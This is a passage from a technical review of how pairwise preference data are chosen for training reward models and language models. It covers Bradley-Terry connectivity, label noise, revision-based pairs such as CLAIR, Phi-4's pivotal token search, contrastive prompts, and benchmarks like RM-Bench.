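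*The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) studies this using a graph with a point for each item and a line for each pair compared. The four answers form two separate pieces, and comparing A with B would join them and put all four on one scale. Connecting $m$ items takes at least $m-1$ pairs, and Kahle and colleagues prove that when the best design uses only that many, it is a path, in which each item is compared with the next. If the scores are evenly spaced, their inequalities imply that such a path is best when each item beats the next at least 74% of the time, because more distant comparisons are then too predictable to be worth making. Neighbors on the path are close in quality, but their texts can differ by any amount.

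Scores can also become unstable when comparisons are sparse or poorly connected, as Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) note in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. Their paper is about grading essays by comparison, where an earlier analysis of 101 datasets suggested that about ten comparisons per essay are enough for a reliable scale.

Preference data for language models fall far short of this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, which ranked 130 models using 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so $N$ responses have only $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

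Ordinary pairs are thus isolated from one another, just as revision pairs are. Both kinds of data are useful only because a reward model computes scores from features that responses share. If citing a source helped A′ beat A, the model can also give B′ a higher score for citing a source. But if every revision changes only facts, the comparisons provide no information about how to rank two original answers that differ in style. Pairs of independent answers cover more kinds of differences.

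Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of connectivity to models that generalise. They consider any two scoring functions that a model could learn. The numerator below is how much the functions differ on the compared pairs, and the denominator is how much they differ on the responses that matter at test time:

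$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}[f-g]}$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores $f$ gives the two responses in a pair. A low $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ means the pairs can hardly distinguish two functions that would rank test responses differently. For a linear model, this happens when some direction in feature space barely varies within pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that accuracy depends on $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ and on the margins, which are the quality gaps between the responses to be ranked.

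They then trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B as features. All four were tested on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from a stronger reward model:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
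| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The Stanford data, which pair replies by different people, did better than the two safety-oriented datasets despite smaller margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the Stanford data's better coverage of the test responses. But four datasets that differ in many ways aren't enough to establish the cause, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having much lower connectivity. In a simulation with 16 items, connectivity fell when the rejected items were almost all very bad or almost all very good.

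The Bradley–Terry model may also fail to describe revision pairs. Under this model, a response whose score is lower by 1 still wins 27% of the time, but a response with a deliberately inserted error may always lose. Pukdee and colleagues warn of such a mismatch when one response is an edit of the other. When the model doesn't fit, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, and more data don't remove the remaining error. In their simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the model didn't fit and 2.8 when it did.

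### Comparisons across prompts

Asking people to compare answers to different prompts would connect the pieces of the graph and supply some of the information that relative preferences leave out. A shift $f(x)$ cancels when both answers share a prompt, but when the prompts are $x_1$ and $x_2$, the term $f(x_1)-f(x_2)$ remains and affects the result. With enough links between prompts, the whole dataset has one unknown constant instead of one for every prompt, so a single reference response would be enough to set a fixed standard.

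Sun and colleagues also show that two random responses tend to differ more in score when they answer different prompts than when they answer the same one. Since many responses to one prompt are close in quality, comparing responses across prompts can bring pairs nearer to the most informative range.

It is less clear whether people can compare answers to different prompts. An annotator would struggle to say whether a poem about a goldfish is better than a proof about prime numbers. Shen, Sun and Ton argue that such comparisons make sense if every answer has a score on one common scale. They point out that a small change in a prompt's wording rarely changes which answers are helpful, so answers to the two versions should be comparable. But they acknowledge that quality may depend on the prompt so irregularly that what a model learns from one prompt doesn't carry over to another.

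In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare answers to different questions without asking anyone to judge the comparisons. Their variant of DPO assumes that the preferred answer to one question is also better than the rejected answer to a related one. For example, it contrasts answers about photosynthesis with answers about why plants need sunlight. The term $Z(x)$ cancels in ordinary DPO but not in this variant. They ignore it, arguing that it should be similar for similar prompts, and give comparisons between unrelated prompts little weight.

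### Choosing pairs for a reward model

Shen, Sun and Ton tested whether the formula helps in practice, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B wrote ten answers to each of 40,000 prompts, and an existing reward model labeled pairs of answers in place of human annotators. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts and assembled 20,000 candidate pairs. They used a selection rule to pick between 125 and 1,000 pairs to label, then retrained a small reward model on all the labels so far. They judged this model by how well it ranked 500 answers to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

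Of the eight selection rules compared, one picks the pairs with the smallest score differences predicted by the current reward model, and another picks those with the largest. A third uses only the features and picks pairs that differ in varied ways. The rule based on Fisher information picks the batch whose total information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if the batch gives no information about some combination of weights, so this rule avoids batches that repeat the same kind of difference. In the example of correctness and length, the determinant is 0 if both features always change together, 0.010 if one changes at a time and 0.026 if length varies at random.

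The determinant rule and a version that accounts for earlier labels gave the best and most stable results for all three models on both datasets. In a small illustration with two features, the rule often paired many points with the same one, which connects the graph. Choosing pairs only because the preference was close, or only because the differences were large, worked less well, as one would expect if both factors matter.

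Allowing pairs from different prompts improved most results, especially for the rule that picks pairs with nearly equal scores. This is probably because equally scored answers to the same prompt are often alike, so their features differ little, while equally scored answers to different prompts can differ a lot. But a reward model labeled the cross-prompt pairs. If it was trained on comparisons within prompts, as most are, its scores for each prompt include an arbitrary offset, and human judgments might not agree with its labels.

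These experiments favor varied pairs over similar ones, though not decisively. The candidates were sampled answers, so the rules could not choose a pair that differed by one deliberate edit. The substitute annotator also never got tired or missed a difference, however much the two answers varied.

An early direct test of similarity found little effect. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) expected pairs with dissimilar responses to be more informative. They selected pairs whose response embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. They then trained reward models on these pairs and on equally large random samples from the same datasets. For models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the selected pairs and the random samples worked about equally well. Only a model with 350 million parameters often benefited from dissimilar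 pairs. The random samples contained both similar and dissimilar pairs, so the test doesn't show how well similar pairs work by themselves. It also didn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant differences, whose effects could have offset each other.

### Label noise in close pairs

The formula treats disagreement between annotators as part of the Bradley–Terry model, so an even split is informative. If errors such as slips or misreadings also flip 30% of all labels at random, a comparison between two equally good responses carries only $(1 - 2 \times 0.3)^2 = 16\%$ of its original information.

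Large datasets can make up for much of this loss. When Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. Random flips pull the predicted probabilities towards 50% but seldom change which of two responses the model scores higher.

In real data, however, errors are more common when the two responses are close in quality. Shen, Sharma and Qin cite an agreement rate of 76% for comparisons of summaries, and earlier evidence that agreement falls as responses get closer in quality. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each. They sorted the pairs into five groups by the difference between the two responses' reward model scores. In the group with the smallest differences, GPT-4 was unanimous on fewer than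 40% of the pairs and agreed with the human labels less than half the time. In the group with the largest differences, it was unanimous on more than half and agreed with the human labels 83% of the time.

Lin and colleagues therefore suggest discarding pairs with small score differences. They trained a reward model on all of their HH-RLHF training pairs, used it to measure the differences, and trained new reward models on the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest ones. They then trained language models with PPO and had GPT-4 compare 512 answers from each with the preferred responses in the test data. The table shows the win rates, with the best subset of each kind:

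| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Reporting the best of several subsets makes both kinds of selection look better than they are, but the gains over random subsets are too large and consistent for this to explain them. Reward models trained instead on the pairs with the smallest differences were right less than half the time.

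Filtering moved the data towards the most informative range, so this result is consistent with the finding that comparisons with predictable results carry little information. The average score difference was between 1.1 and 1.3 in the full data and between 1.9 and 2.1 in the best subsets, still below 2.4, where information peaks for a single feature. Results generally got worse when Lin and colleagues kept less than half of the data, which they attribute to preferences that had become too simple. The filter probably also removed wrongly labelled pairs, because a reward model tends to give small score differences to pairs whose labels contradict the rest of the data.

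Lin and colleagues measured the gap between responses' scores, not the difference between their texts. Their results therefore count against pairs that are close in both text and quality, unless the developer can collect several judgments of each pair, but not against near-identical pairs with a large quality gap. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the win probability of a fairly even pair to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 judgments, depending on the confidence required.

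The best pairs to compare also depend on the amount of noise. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, choosing the most uncertain pairs gave the most accurate rankings at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, a rule designed to spread the estimated scores apart did better.

### Overlap in surveys

The formula also does not account for the fact that people make more mistakes when they have to weigh many differences at once. Health economists have studied this problem in *discrete choice experiments*, surveys that ask people to choose between described options. Researchers can make some attributes the same in both options, a technique called overlap. Overlap reduces the information that an error-free answer would provide, but it makes the question easier.

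In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) tested this trade-off on 3,320 Dutch adults. Each person made 21 choices between two states of health, described by five attributes such as mobility and pain. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the survey. In three of the versions, the two states always matched on three of the five attributes.

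Overlap alone reduced the share of people who gave up during the choices from 13.7% to 9.6%. It also raised choice consistency, the degree to which people's choices follow their preferences instead of chance, by 30%. Overlap combined with colors that highlighted the differences raised consistency by more than 60% and reduced the dropout rate to about 8%. A related abstract by the same team, *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, reports that overlap increased the number of attributes people considered to three of the five, and adding color increased it to four. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* also recommends overlap to keep people from ignoring attributes.

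By a rough calculation, if only two of five attributes differ at a time, consistency must rise by about 60% to make up for the lost information. Each attribute then differs in 40% of the choices, and when choices are nearly even, information grows with the square of consistency. With 30% more consistency, the information on each attribute is $0.4 \times 1.3^2 \approx 0.68$ times what it was, so overlap still loses information overall. With 60% more, the factor is $0.4 \times 1.6^2 \approx 1.02$. For annotators of language model responses, the equivalent of the colors would be highlighting the words that differ, which is practical only if the responses share most of their text.

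The way a survey presents attributes can also change the preferences that researchers measure. *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* describes a survey on chronic lung disease with 15 attributes, arranged in groups. The survey showed groups either folded in, with all attributes in the group at the same level, or folded out, with levels that could vary within the group. Groups had more weight when folded out, possibly because the extra detail drew people's attention to them. If so, annotators who see pairs that differ only in politeness might give politeness more weight than they would when reading whole answers. Their labels would be consistent, but a reward model trained on them could overrate politeness relative to everything the pairs held constant.

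## Experiments with revised responses and single-step contrasts

Independently written responses rarely share most of their text, so developers who want near-identical pairs have to make them, usually by editing an existing answer or by letting two answers diverge at a chosen point. Several teams have trained models on such pairs, and their results test the argument for them more directly than sampled data can.

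### Revising the model's own answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues apply their argument in Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), where "contrastive" means that the paired responses differ only slightly. The model to be trained answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. A stronger model, in the role of a teacher correcting a student, is instructed to make minimal changes that leave the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needs no correction. It first describes the changes it will make and then writes the revision, which becomes the preferred response. No judge compares the two, so the label assumes that the revision is better.

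In 2024 the team used this method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 Turbo as the stronger model. For comparison, they built three other datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

| Dataset | Preferred response | Rejected response | Shared tokens | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy | better of two Llama answers | the worse one | 39% | 1,258 |
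| Off-policy | better of two answers by other models | the worse one | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

The last dataset is a control, for which GPT-4 Turbo, the same strong model used for CLAIR, wrote the preferred responses from scratch instead of revising existing ones. The team discarded outputs in the wrong format and revisions that changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs in every dataset except the on-policy one.

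They trained Llama on each dataset with five objectives: DPO, APO-zero, APO-down, a version of KTO that uses both members of a pair, and plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Each of the 20 runs went through the data 18 times, and the team tested the model after every pass. Their main test was MixEval-Hard, which has 988 questions with known answers from 16 benchmarks. Llama scored 41.45 before this training, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 17 points more. The table shows the gain of the best of the 18 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from each run:

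| Objective | CLAIR | On-policy | Off-policy | Stronger preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +4.65 | +0.80 | −1.70 |
| DPO | +0.55 | +4.00 | +1.10 | −5.00 |
| KTO (paired) | +2.15 | +2.45 | −1.00 | −1.20 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | +3.65 | +2.70 | −6.50 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.65 | +0.65 | −1.95 | +2.45 |

CLAIR with APO-zero gave the largest gain and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. The fine-tuning row needs some caution because the published average over the 18 off-policy checkpoints, −1.63, is higher than the value listed for the best of them, and the entries for CLAIR and on-policy data are identical, including the standard deviations.

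### What the advantage depends on

The best evidence for revision is the comparison with the control, which used fresh answers from the same model. Revised answers did better than fresh ones with all four pairwise objectives, by 3.4 to 9.4 points. They also did better on a second version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, except with APO-down. Fine-tuning on the fresh answers, however, gained 5.05 points on that second version, compared with 2.70 for fine-tuning on the revisions. The harm from fresh answers in pairwise training therefore seems to come from how they differed from the rejected answers, not from low quality.

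D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the result to the smaller differences within the revised pairs, but distance alone does not explain it. Off-policy pairs shared even fewer tokens than the control pairs, yet they did better with every pairwise objective on both versions of the test. A likelier cause is that either model's habits predicted the label in the control data, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred response and Llama wrote every rejected one. In the off-policy data, both responses came from the same pool of models. A revision keeps much of Llama's wording, which removes many of these cues, although flourishes added in revision can still identify the preferred response.

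The comparison between CLAIR and on-policy pairs is also weak evidence about the effect of distance, because the two responses in a pair shared 43% of their tokens in CLAIR and 39% in the on-policy data. The more important difference is that a stronger model corrected CLAIR's preferred responses. A cleaner test would keep the corrections the same and vary how much of the surrounding text changed.

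CLAIR's lead over on-policy pairs also depends on the objective. With DPO, the most common choice, CLAIR gained much less on the first version of the test and about the same on the second (5.05 against 5.20). D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that because the revisions are better than what Llama writes, they suit APO-zero, which raises the probability of preferred responses, whereas DPO behaved like APO-down for most of each run. If this is right, training on near-identical pairs still requires knowing how good the responses are in absolute terms.

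The size of the lead is also uncertain. A score near 50% on 988 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by their test scores favors those that scored well by chance. The best CLAIR checkpoint led the best on-policy one by 3 points on the first version but only 0.6 on the second. CLAIR's advantage is modest but consistent in averages over whole runs, which are steadier. With APO-zero, it gained an average of 2.93 points on the first version and 4.39 on the second, in each case 1.33 more than the best on-policy run.

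More than half of the headline gain came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where the score rose from 34.3 to 49.2. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7 to 39.0. Llama is unlikely to have learned many of the trivia answers from the revisions, so training may have changed how it presents information it had already learned.

On AlpacaEval 2, the best run with on-policy pairs gained 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for the best run with CLAIR pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this test less because an AI judge scores the answers without reference answers. They also doubt its length correction, which estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as its opponent's, an estimate that is unreliable for a model that never writes short answers. But this doubt applies mainly to runs that made answers much longer, and the best on-policy run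 lengthened them less than CLAIR with APO-zero did.

In an appendix experiment, the team split the pairs and trained on single responses with the same loss, which was possible because APO-zero's loss is a sum of one term for each response. The gain fell from 7.65 to 1.40 with CLAIR data but hardly changed with on-policy data. Perhaps this is because CLAIR pairs share more text, and the opposing updates on shared text cancel only if both responses are in the same training batch. But with KTO, splitting the CLAIR pairs improved the result, so the APO-zero result may be chance.

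### Pivotal token search

A revision can still change many things at once. Microsoft trained its 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 partly on pairs that differ in a single token. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes the method for finding these tokens, called *pivotal token search*.

Suppose a model has written the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_i$ of a solution. Its chance of success, $p(\text{success} \mid t_1,\dots,t_i)$, is the probability that it will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. To estimate this, the developers let the model finish the solution many times and count the correct results, using known answers in mathematics and test programs in coding. A token is pivotal if it changes the chance by at least a set threshold:

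$$\big|\,p(\text{success} \mid t_1,\dots,t_i) - p(\text{success} \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\,\big| \;\ge\; p_{\text{gap}}$$

In one example, GPT-4o had to find the constant term $t$ of a cubic polynomial with roots $a+b$, $b+c$ and $c+a$, given another cubic with roots $a$, $b$ and $c$. The constant term is minus the product of the roots, and the answer is 23. After GPT-4o wrote that $t$ "corresponds to the", its chance of success was 42%. The next token, "negative", raised that chance to 93%. GPT-4o was lucky to sample it, since it had a probability of only 31%. The token "product" had a probability of 66%, and presumably often leads to a forgotten minus sign. Soon afterwards, GPT-4o began to write out the product with the token "(a", and its chance of success fell from 95% to 71%, though this attempt still reached the right answer.

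If a developer used the whole solution as a preferred response, DPO would also reinforce "(a", and strongly, because that token had a probability of only 12%. The solution contains other unlikely tokens that have no effect on success, and Abdin and colleagues argue that these add noise.

Testing every token would take too many samples, so the algorithm searches by halves:

1. Estimate the chance of success before and after a segment, starting with the whole solution.
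2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, leave the segment alone.
3. Otherwise split it at the midpoint of its total log-probability and repeat with each half.
4. When a segment is down to one token and the change is still large enough, record that token as pivotal.

If a 256-token solution has one pivotal token and every split is even, the search finds it in eight splits, using about ten estimates instead of 257. The search can miss tokens whose effects offset each other, such as a gain of 30 points followed by a loss of 30 in the same segment. The team used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard ones.

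In each pair, the prompt is the question plus the solution up to the pivotal point. The preferred response is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is one that lowers it. The shared text cancels exactly because all of it is in the prompt and nothing follows the differing token.

These pairs also contain information that ordinary preferences lack. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each token the model might write next. A token that raises the chance of success is therefore better than the model's average choice, and one that lowers it is worse.

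The labels are also specific to the model. In one published pair, for the equation $\frac{1}{2x}=\frac{r-x}{7}$, the preferred response clears the fractions by "cross-multiplying" and the rejected one by "multiplying both sides by" the denominators. Both methods are valid, but the model made fewer mistakes after the first. A model with different weaknesses might need the opposite label.

Phi-4 went through two rounds of DPO. The first used about 250,000 pairs, mostly from pivotal token search. The second used about 840,000 pairs of full responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself, most of them with GPT-4o as the judge. Abdin and colleagues also tested each round without the other:

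| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal tokens only | Judged responses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 77.9 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
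| ArenaHard (chat, AI judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

On reasoning and knowledge, training on pivotal tokens did better than training on judged responses, with less than a third as many pairs. Judged responses did better on ArenaHard, where the judge is itself a version of GPT-4, but they lowered the DROP score by 11 points, a decline that pivotal tokens did not cause.

This shows that single-token pairs can work in a serious training run, but the two rounds differ in more than how similar the paired responses are. The pivotal pairs come from questions with checkable answers, many of them in mathematics and coding, so better results on such questions are to be expected. Pairing full correct and incorrect solutions to the same questions would have made a fairer comparison.

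### Pairs that differ in one reasoning step

The two responses in a pair can also be different versions of one whole reasoning step. Suppose the model's chance of solving a problem falls from 80% to 10% at the fourth step of a solution. The prompt then contains the question and the first three steps, the rejected response is the faulty fourth step, and the preferred response is a version of that step from which the model usually goes on to solve the problem.

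A person or an AI judge can evaluate a step directly. Nobody could say in general whether "negative" is a better token than "product", so pairs of tokens depend on repeated sampling and a reliable check of the final answer. But two versions of a step can differ in wording and detail as well as in correctness, so comparing steps brings back some irrelevant differences.

A developer can also find the critical point with a second model. Abdin and colleagues cite earlier work that used a model trained on failed solutions to help estimate which tokens had contributed to a failure. The method gave those tokens more weight in rejected responses but had difficulty with preferred ones. Pivotal token search measures success directly instead of relying on a learned estimate.

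*Mining or Synthesis?* uses correction only for problems on which sampling fails. The model attempts each problem twice. If both attempts are right, the problem is discarded. If only one is right, the two attempts form an ordinary pair. If both are wrong, a corrected solution becomes the preferred response. Many of the resulting pairs are not near-identical, because two independent attempts can differ from the first line. The paper argues that correction works better than more random sampling where the model has a real weakness.

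### Contrasting prompts

Developers can also change the instructions that produce a response instead of editing the response itself. In *RLCD* (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a model answer two copies of each prompt. The copies differed only in a short note in parentheses, which asked for a harmless response in the first and a harmful one in the second. They automatically labeled the answer to the first copy as preferred.

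The two prompts should differ as much as possible in the quality the developers care about and as little as possible in everything else. If one prompt were longer or more formal, its answers might be too, and the model would learn that difference in training. Matching the prompts controls only systematic differences, but the model still writes two separate answers, which may have almost no words in common. In one published pair, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. One answer begins "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons" and the other "By all means, please do".

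The method widens the quality gap without making the responses near-identical. Yang and colleagues say it gives up examples close to the boundary between good and bad in return for more accurate labels. The usual alternative at the time was to have a model judge two sampled answers, but small models often could not tell which was better. When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA labelled its own answers for harmlessness, a preference model trained on those labels agreed with human judgments only 35.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. With contrasting prompts, agreement was 52.4%, still close to chance.

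The team then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on each kind of data. GPT-4 judged the model trained with contrasting prompts more harmless in 84.8% of comparisons and, on a separate set of prompts, more helpful in 85.4%. When a 30-billion-parameter model produced and labelled the data, these figures fell to 60.3% and 47.8%.

Another test kept the answers from the contrasting prompts but had the model relabel them. When the smaller model did the relabelling, GPT-4 preferred the results from the original labels on harmlessness 86% of the time. With the larger model, that fell to 54.6%, and GPT-4 preferred the relabelled version for story outlines. The original labels therefore helped largely because they avoided a weak judge, and this benefit has probably shrunk as judges have improved. Yang and colleagues suggest that, with a judge that can tell close answers apart, one could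 deliberately make the two answers more similar.

Labels assigned by prompt can also be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a model may misunderstand the instruction or produce a bad answer by chance. Its method uses the contrasting prompts twice, first to generate the answers and then to score them and estimate how much better one is than the other.

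### Human edits and damaged photographs

People can also revise responses, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 3. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that those edits seem to have been intended to widen the quality gap rather than to keep the responses similar. An annotator who may rewrite anything is likely to improve several aspects at once, so human edits can test near-identical pairs only if the instructions limit what may change.

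Developers can also start with something good and make it worse. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this for image generators. In existing datasets, a generator usually made both images in a pair, and even the preferred one may have distorted details or unnatural colors. The label then does not show what a good image looks like. The team instead used professional photographs as the preferred images. To make the rejected ones, a program located the most prominent region of each photograph and a fairly weak generator redrew that region, leaving the rest intact.

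Training had two stages. The first moved the generator towards the photographs in general, by contrasting them with its own images. The second applied a version of DPO to the damaged pairs. With only 512 pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 did as well as or better than a version trained on 851,000 human-labelled pairs on all six automatic measures. The table shows two of these measures, one that predicts human preferences (HPSv3) and one for technical image quality (DeQA):

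| Training | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Damaged pairs only | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| First stage only | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Both stages | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Both stages, with wholly new rejected images | 7.09 | 4.00 |
| 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 6.80 | 3.78 |

The damaged pairs alone barely raised the predicted preference, though they accounted for most of the gain in technical quality. Chen and colleagues think photographs are too unlike the generator's own output for pairs alone to be effective. The first stage addresses this by giving the generator information about absolute desirability, in the form of a standard to approach.

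The fifth row is the most relevant to the question of distance, because the rejected image was a new picture generated from the photograph's caption and could differ from the preferred image everywhere. The results were about as good as with local damage. In this experiment, a high-quality preferred image mattered more than a near-identical rejected one, which agrees with what Pan and colleagues found for text.

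### Training reward models on edited answers

Edited pairs can also train reward models. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts with an ordinary preference dataset. A language model lists the qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then edits the answers to change one quality at a time. The researchers keep mainly the pairs that a reward model trained on the original data ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

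Crome also trains on a new kind of tie, made by pairing two answers with an unrelated question, to which both are equally useless. If the reward model still scores one higher, the difference must come from something like length or style, and training pushes the two scores together. Developers therefore don't need to know in advance which irrelevant features the model has learned to reward.

The tests used UltraFeedback as the original data and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. With Gemma 2 9B as the base, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model scored 79.1% on RewardBench. An earlier method for making reward models robust reached 83.5%, and Crome reached 85.5%. The gain over the earlier method came mostly from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%. Accuracy on the hardest chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%.

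A second benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or format of test examples without changing their meaning. When the reward model compared two answers directly, Crome did better than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of change. The gains do not depend entirely on a strong editor. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B as the editor, Crome scored 67.9% on reWordBench, compared with 64.7% for the earlier method and 60.0% for the standard reward model.

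The researchers tried several kinds of ties, and adding any of them to the edited pairs worked better than using edited pairs alone. This fits the argument that a near-identical pair cannot correct a bias towards a feature that both answers share.

### Tests with subtly different answers

RewardBench is a weak test of whether a reward model detects small errors. Scores on it are close to the maximum, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). Also, in many of its mathematics questions, the preferred answer puts its result in a box and the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can choose correctly without checking any mathematics.

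*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built to address such problems. One example pairs two statements about Schrödinger's cat that differ in one word. The correct one says the cat illustrates quantum "superposition", and the wrong one says "entanglement". A reward model based on Llama 3 8B gave them almost equal scores, 4.48 and 4.47, and gave a longer version of the wrong statement a higher score, 4.66.

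The benchmark contains every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three "hard" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" ones. The best of nearly 40 reward models in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, an average of 70.1%. It was right in only 28.4% of hard comparisons of mathematics answers, so style often outweighed correctness.

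*Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% for the successor, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, almost 23 points above its predecessor. Both Skywork models have 8 billion parameters and start from Llama 3.1, so the improvement came from better training, not size. Small reward models can evidently distinguish correct from incorrect answers when the style is misleading. *Skill-RM* also reports 91.5% for its own method, in which a language model follows a set evaluation procedure.

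However, only part of RM-Bench compares near-identical responses. The breakdown in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that 129 of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts are chat questions, where the wrong answer is a copy of the right one with errors inserted. For the 757 mathematics and coding prompts, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers from GPT-4o and chose a correct and an incorrect one, which may use quite different methods. The remaining 441 prompts are about safety, and their paired responses differ clearly because one refuses and the other complies.

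The evidence linking RM-Bench scores to the quality of trained language models is also tentative. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained on them, and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results on mathematics, coding and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few models, neither correlation was statistically significant.

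## When similar pairs lower the probability of the preferred response

CLAIR's revisions improved a model much less when it was trained with DPO than with APO-zero. One possible reason is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*, in which the training loss goes down while the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls below its starting value. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test data, so the effect isn't limited to the pairs used in training.

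When a preferred response becomes less likely, some other responses must become more likely. Displacement is *benign* if these are about as good as the preferred response, such as the same answer in other words, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning. DPO's loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probabilities of the two responses in the pair.

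### Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never"

Other researchers had blamed displacement on long responses, large datasets or models with too little capacity. Razin and colleagues produced it without any of these. Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a short round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

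| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | "yes", "Yes" after a space |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

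The largest fall in the preferred response's probability was harmless, because the probability shifted to other spellings of "Yes". The damage came from pairs of responses with similar meanings. Models trained to say "No" instead of "Never" became more likely to say "Yes".

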